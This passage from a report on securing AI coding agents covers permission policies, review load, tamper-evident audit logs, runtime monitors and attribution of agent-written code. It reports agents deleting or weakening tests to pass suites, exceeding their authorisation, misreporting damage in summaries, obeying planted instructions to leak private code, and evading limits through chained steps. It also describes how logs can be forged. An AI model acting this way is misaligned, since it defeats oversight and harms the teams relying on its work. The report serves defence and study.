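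OWASP warns that workflow definitions, Dockerfiles, Makefiles and the install scripts in package files may run automatically during a build, an installation or a deployment. A one-line change to one of these files can send a deployment key to a stranger. OWASP says such changes should require explicit approval. It also says workflows should identify any outside component by its exact commit, because the component's owner can later move a version label to different code.

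A new dependency, an outside package the project uses, brings in code that doesn't appear in the diff. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register malicious packages under those names. OWASP recommends a list of approved packages and an automated check that rejects packages below a minimum age. An age limit gives others time to discover a malicious package, but it also delays urgent security updates unless the team makes exceptions.

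If an agent follows a planted instruction and can edit its own instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, the attack can continue into later sessions. An attacker can also write a rule that makes the agent request permissions it doesn't need.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the permissions in a rules file. A model translates the file into a list of permissions, and Aletheia then runs the task in sandboxes with and without one of them. If both results pass the functional tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. This approach measures the need for a permission instead of asking a model to guess, but it can miss needs that the tests don't cover. For example, a permission that the project needs once a year would look unnecessary in a test of its daily work.

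Test files deserve more care than they usually get, because step 3 of the repository gate relies on them. An agent can make a failing suite pass by deleting the failing tests or weakening what they check. OWASP recommends automatically flagging deleted tests and having a person review every test the agent changes.

Teams can enforce most of this by file path. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file assigns reviewers to specific paths, and a branch rule can require their approval. This helps with what OWASP calls the most common review failure in agent-driven coding, in which reviewers focus on the change they asked for and miss the agent's edits elsewhere. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, also single out high-impact file paths as a place where agents' work can outpace human review.

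### Can a model choose its own permissions?

To issue a narrow token or write a path rule, someone has to decide what the task requires. Developers don't want to do this for every request, so an obvious idea is to have a model write the policy.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can limit an agent's permissions to what a task needs, using AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, a model received the instruction and the environment and had to list the files the agent should be allowed to read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the task and a set of attacks succeeded under the permissions the model listed.

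Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore reduce the excess permissions but make it leave out more of the needed ones. More reasoning time didn't help, because it only made each model more consistent in granting permissions too broadly or too narrowly.

Yan, Weng and colleagues then had the model work in two steps, first simulating the task to list everything it might need, then examining each permission. On tasks involving sensitive files, this raised success by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested. The method takes little effort to try because it needs no new model.

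Some tasks have more than one minimal set of permissions. Removing any permission from one of these sets would make the task fail, yet the sets authorise different operations. The principle of least privilege doesn't determine which set to grant, so someone has to judge which would do less harm if misused. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. It found more than one minimal set for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services.

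A good policy also needs enforcement, because agents don't reliably stay within limits they have only been told about. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of delegated tasks. Ordinary pressures in the work caused more of these violations than malicious instructions did. The 290 public reports show a similar pattern.

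Enforcement can be very precise when the steps are predictable. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a model turns the user's request into code, and the system uses that code to derive rules for the exact operations and values the task needs. A verifier checks every tool call against these rules, and it blocked all 634 hostile calls in the tests. This result depends on the model writing correct code at the start. The method also suits a request such as paying a known bill better than a debugging session, in which each step depends on the last.

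Agents finish less work under tighter permissions. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on a benchmark of terminal tasks under increasingly strict company policies, including scoped credentials and read-only file systems. The effect on performance and cost varied by model, so an agent that does well with full access may not be the best choice under tight limits.

### Elastic least privilege

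Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise between granting broad, fixed permissions and prompting for every extension. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can get more for a limited time, within a limit its owner sets, and each extension uses part of a budget that refills. The agent can see how much of the budget an extension would use, so it could choose a plan that needs less authority. An issuer outside the agent grants and withdraws the permissions.

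The price of the borrowed permissions, per minute, is:

s · (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the power of each permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination of three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 when the session has one of these properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer always refuses a request that would add the third.

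In the worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. An agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository, and its session already includes untrusted issue text. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for a repeat request. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for six more uses 93 units, while one that requests both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240.

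The same rules apply when a planted instruction tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking the agent's attempt to open a public pull request, which would complete the forbidden combination. It also blocks a second attempt after the read permissions have ended, since the private code may still be in the model's prompt.

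Over any period, the budget ensures that the borrowed power multiplied by the minutes held can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra the owner approves. For an hour in this example, the limit is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, equivalent to reading 15 repositories for the whole hour, and the multipliers lower the real figure. But copying a repository may take seconds, so limiting time is weak protection against theft. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding permissions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

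The proposal has not yet been tested with a real agent. Its example is a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the model, and nobody knows whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. The bound also assumes that every credential passes through the issuer, so one forgotten key in a settings file would defeat it. The ceiling is the easiest part for teams to adopt now. They could keep private code out of any session where the agent reads strangers' text and can publish. This would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

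### What happens to review when agents write most of the code

The repository gate depends on someone having time to read the pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

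The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
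| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and their number rose even faster because the total was growing too. If that comparison covers the same period as the growth in volume, the number rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose, by roughly two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work but still falling behind.

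Code quality showed no sharp decline. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

A steady merge rate is poor evidence of quality because the company had changed how it approved code. If reviewers approve more readily, or software approves for them, worse code can merge at the same rate. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they count only faults that someone noticed and chose to reverse. A security hole that nobody has found produces no revert, and neither does a bug that a developer patches with a new change. Reverts can also increase while their share of pull requests falls. The study estimates that, at April 2026 usage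 levels, adopting AI multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and total pull requests by 1.8.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower or hidden harm. That is a fair reading of one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. It does not support the idea that the missing human reviews were unnecessary.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use throughout the period. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both groups, to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and 46% for the rest.

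*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found the opposite trend, with the share of agents' pull requests merged without review falling from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. The paper averages across repositories, so a small project counts as much as a huge one, whereas He and colleagues counted every pull request in a single company. Projects may well have become more careful with their first few agent contributions while heavy users ran short of reviewers.

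Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Unreviewed test changes can do harm, because a weakened test lets later faults pass undetected.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. Requiring one approval won't meet these aims, because an approval without comment is enough to satisfy the rule, and about half of the company's pull requests received no more than that from a human reviewer. A team with too few reviewers would do better to let low-risk source changes through on automated checks and reserve human review for workflow files, dependencies, agent instructions and tests.

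## Keeping an audit log the agent cannot alter

Reviewers miss some harmful changes and never see others, such as the deletion of a local file. Investigators then have to find out what changed, which action changed it and what else the agent did in the same session. They also need a list of the secrets the agent read, because the team must replace those even if every file is intact. Finally, they need to know which person or rule allowed the action, so that the team can correct the approval or the rule.

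An audit log records a process's actions and their effects in a form the process can't alter. The agent's closing summary doesn't qualify, since agents often miss or misreport their own damage. The session transcript is more useful, but it lists commands, not their hidden effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a malicious dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers), but the transcript would show an ordinary build.

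The agent can often change the transcript too. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite.

### Four levels of record

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build, and the agent runs `make build`. A clean-up step in the Makefile deletes `data/prices.csv`, which nobody has committed to Git. The step then syncs the folder to cloud storage, deleting the copy there too.

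| Level | Record in the example | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Get the build working again" | Nobody asked for a deletion | Everything the agent did |
| Tool call | `make build`, allowed by a rule, finished without error | The command, its time and its approval | Both deletions |
| Operating-system effect | A process started by `make` deleted `data/prices.csv`, and another connected to the storage service | The lost file and the process responsible | The reason, and what the service did |
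| Outside service's log | The token `upload-key` deleted `prices.csv` | The lost remote copy and the credential used | The agent, the command and the local deletion |

An investigator with only the first two levels would see a successful build. Operating-system records would also show the deletion, but not its purpose. OpenAI similarly notes that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, so defenders have to work out why Codex did it. The service's log is the hardest for the agent to alter because the service keeps it on its own machines. But if the agent used the developer's token, the log entry looks like the developer's work.

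On Linux, the kernel's audit system can record which processes open or delete chosen files, and the experimental file system YoloFS records the file changes each command makes. Comparing a folder before and after a command would also reveal a deletion, but not that a script had read an SSH key, because reading leaves the file unchanged.

The levels of logging are much more useful when they share identifiers. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on in Claude Code, each shell command inherits an identifier for the tool call that started it. A program that supports the identifier can include it in its own records. For other programs, the investigator has to match entries by process number and time.

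### What a log entry should contain

A minimal entry for the build command could look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:09 to 14:02:14 UTC | Puts entries from different logs in order |
| Session | Session 4471, call 38 | Leads to the agent's other actions |
| Model and harness version | Exact model name; harness 2.3.1 | Identifies the default rules in force and other work by the same model |
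| Responsible person | R. Silva | Someone who can explain the request |
| Tool call | `make build` in `/home/rsilva/shop` | Allows someone to repeat the command on a copy |
| Permission decision | Allowed by the rule for `make`; no prompt | Identifies the rule to correct |
| Files read and changed | Read 213 files; deleted `data/prices.csv` | Lists what to restore and which secrets to replace |
| Result | No error reported | Shows whether the command finished |

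The harness should write the first part of the log entry before the command runs and complete it afterwards. If it waits for the result before writing anything, a command that crashes the computer leaves no entry.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a fuller record that includes the permissions in the agent's token at the time of the call and links between each action and the information it depended on. These links could help an investigator trace a bad command back to a web page with planted instructions. According to the paper, they are also the part of the record that takes the most resources to store and search.

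### What the standard and the main tools record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting records from running programs. It calls the record of one operation, from start to finish, a span. An April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for tool calls, with fields for the tool's name, the call's ID, the arguments, the result and the type of any error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version, a conversation ID, the model requested and the model that responded.

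The tool-call span lists no field for the permission decision, the responsible person or the files changed. It also leaves out arguments and results unless someone opts in, because they may contain sensitive information. With the default fields, the entry for the invented build would show that the agent used its shell tool for five seconds without an error, but not that the command was `make build`.

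OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the move happened in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Teams that build searches and alerts on the conventions' fields may have to rewrite those searches and alerts later.

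Claude Code and Codex both export records through OpenTelemetry and add some of the missing fields. Claude Code logs an event for each prompt, model request, request error and tool result, according to Anthropic. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring company Last9, also lists an event for each answered permission prompt and an ID shared by all events that follow from one user prompt.

*Codex CLI Observability* (2026) describes an event, logged at the start of each Codex session, that records the approval policy and sandbox settings. Later events record whether each tool call was allowed, the source of that decision and how the call ended. Codex can also log the connections its network proxy allowed or refused. OpenAI's *Governance* describes a separate Compliance API that companies can use to export Codex logs for security and legal work.

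These records have some gaps that an administrator might not expect. By default, Claude Code removes prompt text and tool details from traces. Even with tool content turned on, it records output only from calls that return successfully, so the trace contains no output from a call that raises an error.

Anthropic states that a repository's settings, or a developer's own, can also turn off a whole type of Claude Code record, such as log events, though a repository's settings can't send the records to a different server. Administrators can prevent records from being turned off by fixing both the destination and the types of record in centrally managed settings, since fixing the destination alone isn't enough.

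### How a hash chain reveals changes

The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to another machine that allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Someone with administrator rights on that machine could still rewrite the log, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short value. In practice, nobody can find two inputs that give the same value. In a hash chain, each entry is stored with a hash that also covers the previous hash:

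h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Suppose a log has 500 entries and someone changes entry 200. The entry no longer matches h_200. If the person replaces h_200 with the correct new value, h_201 no longer matches, because it was calculated using the old h_200. Each replacement causes the same problem at the next entry, through entry 500.

But H is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate the 301 hashes from entry 200 onwards in well under a second, and the forged log will then pass every check. They can also delete the last 50 entries, since the first 450 still form a valid chain. The chain therefore has to be combined with something the agent can't reach.

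One option is an outside anchor, a copy of the latest hash on another system. If another server saved h_500 at noon, any later change to the first 500 entries will produce a different hash. Entries written after noon have no such protection until the next copy. Another option is a signer, a separate process that signs each entry with a private key. An agent without the key can't sign a rewritten chain. It might still delete the newest entries from a file it can write to, so a signer works best with an anchor.

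*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain as the anchor. A blockchain is useful when several organisations need the same evidence and none trusts another to keep it. For a single company, a server outside the agent's reach is usually simpler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

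Neither an anchor nor a signer can prove that the log is complete, because both protect entries only after they reach it. An action that was never logged leaves no broken link. Teams can find some omissions by comparing the audit log with records made independently. For example, if GitHub's log shows a push from the agent's account but the audit log has no matching command, an entry is missing. Tamper evidence also can't restore a deleted entry, so the team still needs a second copy of the log.

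### Tracekit and Tracekit Box

Tracekit is an open-source system that sends an agent's tool calls to a signer the agent can't reach. The signer checks each call against a policy before it runs and signs the decision. Tracekit adds the record to a hash chain for that run and to a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. That final hash covers every record. A proof that a particular record is included needs at most 13 hashes in a tree of 5,978 records.

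Tracekit can't sign what it never receives. An agent in an ordinary environment can open a connection or write a file without triggering the recorder. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, tries to close this gap by running each job in a Firecracker micro-virtual machine with no network card. The only ways out are a few channels to the host computer, which Ghosh calls doors. A job goes through them as follows:

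1. **Start.** Box copies the project into the virtual machine, leaving out the `.git` folder and credential files.
2. **Commands.** When someone on the host starts a command in the machine, the signer has to allow it first.
3. **Connections.** A proxy on the host checks the address, and the signer decides on the connection. If the destination isn't on the allowlist, the connection then waits up to two minutes for a person's approval.
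4. **Secrets.** The virtual machine holds only a placeholder for each key. The proxy inserts the real value in requests to approved hosts and records its use.
5. **Changes.** The work comes back as a patch, a list of file changes. The signer decides on every file before Box writes any of them to the real project.
6. **Export.** Box produces a signed file that anyone can check without a network connection.

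Box won't start without a signer unless the operator chooses a mode that records nothing. If it can't save an essential record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the virtual machine and adds an entry counting the lost records. Without that entry, a reader couldn't tell whether an event never happened or just wasn't recorded.

All 13 end-to-end checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including start-up. They covered cases such as an attempt to send a secret in the wrong part of a request. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, 46 of which recorded decisions on seven commands and 39 connections, and the exported file passed verification. These results show that the main parts work together. Ghosh has not measured the delay that signing adds, and nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape.

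The developers also ran automated tests that fed malformed input to the parts of Box that handle data from the agent or the network. The tests found nine faults, which the developers fixed. In the most serious, a specially written request could have caused some web servers to pass a real credential to another site, while the signed record named only the approved site. The misleading record would still have had a valid signature, because a signer signs whatever description it receives.

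How much a verified file proves depends on who could have used the signing key.

| Where the signer runs | Who could forge a record |
|---|---|
| Under the same user as Box | Any process of that user outside the virtual machine |
| Under its own user on the same computer | An administrator, or anyone who controls that user |
| With a witness on another computer | A forger could still sign a false new record, but the witness would expose later rewriting |

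The witness is an outside anchor that signs the tree's current state. Every run that Ghosh reports used the weakest arrangement, in which the signer runs under the same user and there is no witness.

Box also doesn't record individual processes inside the virtual machine. If the agent itself runs there, Box records the command that launched the agent but not `make build`. In the invented example, the deletion of `data/prices.csv` would show up in the patch, and the original would stay on the developer's disk until someone applied the patch. The connection to the storage service would appear as a host name and port, and by default Box would inspect the request only if it had a secret assigned to that service. A team would still need the harness's log to connect these effects to a tool call.

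### Detecting harm during a session

A monitor that reads log entries as they arrive can pause the session and may prevent a loss, while someone who reads the log the next morning may only be able to explain it. The monitor can also catch harmful sequences of actions that pass a check on each action alone. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records, compress files and upload build reports to an approved site. Each permission is reasonable, but if the agent uses them in that order on the same data, it publishes the customer records.

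OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for long periods inside the company. Its steps could look acceptable one at a time but add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

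OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. The result is encouraging but hard to compare with the classifier tests described earlier, because OpenAI published no error rates and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its original actions. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

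A simpler monitor can apply fixed rules to the log. One rule might pause any session that has read a credential file and then tries to contact a new host. Such rules take little compute and are predictable, but they catch only combinations that someone thought of. They also depend on a record of file reads, which tool-call logs usually lack for shell commands.

Monitoring is too slow to replace limits. In Tracekit Box, the host checks every two seconds during the first minute, and every 15 seconds after that, whether the signer has ordered a pause. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it could have started and finished between two of the later checks.

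### The costs of keeping records

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. By default, Claude Code truncates each piece of tool content it records at 60 KB. If an agent made 10,000 calls a day and each logged one piece of that size, the log would grow by 600 MB a day. An entry without content might take 2 KB, so the same calls would add 20 MB a day. A team could therefore keep the short entries for a long time and delete the tool content after a few weeks.

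Secrets in the log are a more serious problem. When a failed command prints an access token, the harness may copy the token into a log that more people can read than had access to the token. Removing it later is difficult if the log is a hash chain, because deleting an entry looks the same as tampering.

Teams can delete logged content without breaking the hash chain if they store the content elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for sensitive content in production, partly because it allows separate access controls. Tracekit's exported files contain a keyed hash of each observation instead of its text. An unkeyed hash would be riskier for short secrets, because someone could hash likely guesses and look for a match.

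The log also records what the people using the agents do. Claude Code's events can include a developer's email address, and a full record contains everything the developer typed and when. A manager could use the data to compare employees' output, which would give developers a reason to avoid the logged tool. Companies can reduce the problem by letting only investigators read the log, limiting how long they keep prompts and telling employees what the log is for.

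Alerts also take up people's time. If a company runs 5,000 sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewers get 50 false alerts. At ten minutes each, checking them takes more than eight hours a day, and the reviewers will probably start closing alerts unread. The company would do better to alert people only about harm that is hard to undo, and leave the rest in the log for later searches. It should also alert someone when records stop arriving. Anthropic warns that if a script supplying login details for the log server fails, the server receives nothing from that session until the script works again.

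## Attributing changes to agents and people

An audit log is most useful to someone who already knows which session went wrong, but a developer who finds a bad line of code months later has to trace it back to its session. This requires a record of the session, the agent and model version that produced the line, the person who requested the work and the person who accepted it. Git has fields for authorship but doesn't verify their contents.

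### What Git stores

A Git commit holds the saved files, a link to the previous commit, a message and two identities. The author wrote the change, and the committer created the commit. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch someone else emailed. Git takes the name and email address for each from settings on the user's computer, so an agent on a developer's laptop normally commits under the developer's name, and anyone could commit under an agent's name.

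The message can end with trailers, which are lines made up of a label and a value. Here is an invented example:

```
Round prices before adding them up

Totals could differ from the receipt by a cent.

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
Signed-off-by: R. Silva <rsilva@example.com>
```

The top line is the summary that Git shows in lists of commits, and the sentence below it gives the reason for the change. The `Co-authored-by` line credits Claude as an additional author, and GitHub displays Claude as one. In this form, the line doesn't include the model version or session. Many projects use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a standard statement that a contributor has the right to submit the code. In those projects, the `Signed-off-by` line means that R. Silva is making that statement, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

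Trailers are ordinary text, so anyone who can commit can add, change or delete them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes that agents sometimes capitalize the co-author trailer as `Co-Authored-By`, so a search for it should ignore case.

A developer can also sign a commit with a private key. The signature shows that someone with access to the key signed exactly this commit. But a person can sign code that a model wrote, and an agent can sign as the developer if it can use the developer's key. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make through its website. That signature shows that GitHub created the commit, but not who wrote its code.

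### Separate accounts for agents

Some agents commit from their own accounts. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) used author accounts to identify commits by Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. A separate account makes an agent's work easy to filter, but it doesn't by itself identify the model version or the person who requested the work. A team also needs the server's record of which account pushed each commit, because the author field can contain any name.

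Many agents leave nothing in their commits that identifies them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found Cursor's configuration file in 28,909 projects in a December 2024 snapshot, but no commits that it could attribute to Cursor. A configuration file shows that someone set up an agent in the project, but not which changes the agent made.

### Records for individual lines

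When a person and two agents have all contributed to a commit, a single label on the whole commit doesn't show who wrote which lines. Line-level records link each range of lines to the agent that produced it.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for these records. A record can contain the commit, the tool and its version, the model, a link to the conversation and the line numbers. The format classifies each contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To trace a line, a developer uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up that commit's record.

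The format is still a draft and requires very little. A record can attribute lines 1 to 50 of a file to AI and be valid without naming a model, conversation or commit. The format has no standard field for the person who requested or accepted the work. Its rule for version numbers allows "0.1" but not "0.1.0", which the published example uses. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an outside assessment, reported early interest from teams in April and gave the format its "Assess" rating.

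Git AI, an open-source Git extension that is now part of OpenAI, already collects line-level records:

1. After each tool call that edits files or runs a shell command, the harness calls the extension, which compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's.
2. If a person edits the files between agent runs, the extension marks those lines as human.
3. When someone commits, the extension attaches a Git note, a piece of text that Git stores outside the commit. The note lists the line ranges for each session, along with the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the transcript.

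This depends on every harness reporting its edits correctly. Git AI's *Changelog* describes updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor that changed the names or format of tool calls, after which some of the agents' edits silently went unrecorded. A team that assumed a person wrote every line without an agent record would have misattributed those edits.

An agent that can write to the `.git` folder can also alter the notes stored there. Another open-source tool, agentdiff, signs each record, but this helps only if the agent can't use the signing key.

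### What survives a merge, a copy or an edit

Git calculates a commit's ID from its contents, including the message and author. A rebase recreates a branch's commits on top of newer work, and a squash merge combines a whole branch into one commit. Both common operations replace the original commits with new ones that have new IDs. Anything attached to an old ID, such as a label identifying the agent, doesn't carry over unless a tool moves it. An agent that uses a developer's account has no such label.

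| Method | Squash merge | Rebase | Copy to another file | Later human edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | Survives only if it reaches the new message | Survives unless someone edits the message | The new commit's label applies | Edited lines point to the person's commit |
| Agent's own account | The new commit may have a different author | The author stays and the committer changes | The new commit's author applies | Edited lines point to the person's commit |
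| Platform signature | Lost, though the platform may sign the new commit | Lost | Covers only the original commit | Covers only the original commit |
| Agent Trace | Left to each tool | Left to each tool | A hash can match unchanged text | A record can mark the range as mixed |
| Git AI | Survives locally; merges on a website need an extra component | As for a squash merge | Renaming with `git mv` loses the record | The tool records which lines a person replaced |

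The extra component matters because many teams merge pull requests on GitHub's website, where an extension on a developer's laptop can't control the new commit. Git AI offers CI jobs and a paid version to handle these merges. Its developers have also had to fix cases where squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks lost records or assigned them to the wrong author.

Copied code is hard to attribute with any method. According to an October 2025 version of Git AI's documentation, pasted code did not keep its attribution. `git blame` has an option that searches for copied lines, but it matches text, so a few edits to the copy can prevent a match.

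### How much agent-written code has a label

Nobody knows what share of agent-written code in public repositories is labelled, because nobody can count the unlabelled code. But researchers can compare different kinds of label, and each kind alone misses a great deal.

Khosravani and Mockus searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for signs of coding agents: bot accounts, configuration files, text in commit messages and suffixes on author names. They checked 495 detections by hand. In the October 2025 snapshot, they found 850,157 commits with a Claude Code label. Searching for Claude's own account, as most adoption studies do, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Almost all the others were identifiable only by a trailer or another line in the commit message.

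The results also depend on whether researchers count commits or pull requests. An independent collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 contained 814,522 by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits with a Codex label. They attribute the difference to workflow, since Codex's work often arrives through squash merges that remove the agent's name, while Claude Code commits directly.

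If labels are missing, a detector might recognise an agent's work from its content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established, active repositories. They removed the labels from commits by five agents and trained detectors to distinguish these commits from those that had no recognised label to begin with. Agents made about 6% of the commits in the test set.

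The most precise detector found half of the agents' commits, and a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. In 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 88, and only 29 of those would be by agents. Some of the other flagged commits may also be by agents whose labels someone removed, but nobody can tell which. A recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, was not clearly better than the trained detectors when asked to judge the commits.

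The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the detectors were only slightly better than chance at recognising Claude Code. A developer could therefore hide much of the evidence by asking the agent for short messages.

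When commits don't label an agent's work, disputes over whether AI wrote the code can be impossible to settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits had no agent label, and the available evidence didn't conclusively support either account.

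Labels can also be false. In spring 2026, the VS Code editor added a Copilot co-author line to commits that people had written without Copilot, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed. A label added to every commit doesn't show which ones an agent helped write, so tools should add one only when they have recorded an agent's edit. Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording attribution at the moment of the commit, because later detection can't recover it.

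### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review all of it, make sure it meets the licence requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for it.

The Linux kernel credits the agent in a separate trailer, `Assisted-by`. The original format is `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, optionally followed by other tools. The rule followed a discussion at the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for it, promised to write it down but not to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The kernel project can't check how a contributor wrote a patch, so it relies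 on contributors to disclose their use of agents honestly.

Some kernel developers consider the label too detailed. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the agent and version with the word "LLM". He argued that naming models gives software companies free advertising and adds little or no useful information. In an earlier draft, he pointed out that reviewers would still know from a general label to take care. Another proposed patch, *Documentation*, would have deleted the attribution section.

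Brauner's argument is reasonable for a reviewer, who has to read the patch closely whichever model helped write it. The model version becomes useful later, if someone discovers a fault in one version.

### Finding the work of a faulty model

Suppose a company learns that code written by one model version often has a particular security flaw. The code checks that a user has logged in, but not that the requested record belongs to that user. A text search won't find a missing check, so people have to read the code.

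In this invented case, the company used the version for eight weeks and merged 2,000 commits, 300 of which contain code from that version. Squash merges removed the trailer from 60 of the 300. Another 360 commits have the same trailer but come from other versions of the product. The line-level tool failed to record 15 of the 300 after a harness update. Reading a commit takes ten minutes.

| Available record | Commits to read | Relevant commits found | Relevant commits missed | Reading time |
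|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of use only | 2,000 | 300 | 0 | 333 hours |
| Trailer with the product's name | 600 | 240 | 60 | 100 hours |
| Trailer with the model version | 240 | 240 | 60 | 40 hours |
| Line-level records | 285 | 285 | 15 | 48 hours |

Adding the version to the trailer saves 60 hours and requires no new system. Line-level records reveal 45 more commits in this example, because the tool carried the records through the squash merges. They also show reviewers the relevant lines, which should make each commit quicker to read. A team that kept its trailers through every merge would gain less from line-level records.

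With line-level records, the team would proceed as follows:

1. Search the records for the model version and list the commits and line ranges.
2. Find where those lines are now, since later work may have moved or changed them.
3. Read each function that contains them and look for the missing check.
4. Search other files for copies of any flawed function, including copies that people or other agents made.
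5. Check for gaps by comparing the list with the session logs, which also contain the model version.

Without line-level records, the team could still use the session logs to narrow the search, but it would have to match sessions to commits by time and file name. The 60 commits without trailers are the greatest danger, because a team that searches only by trailer would not know they exist.

### Cause and responsibility

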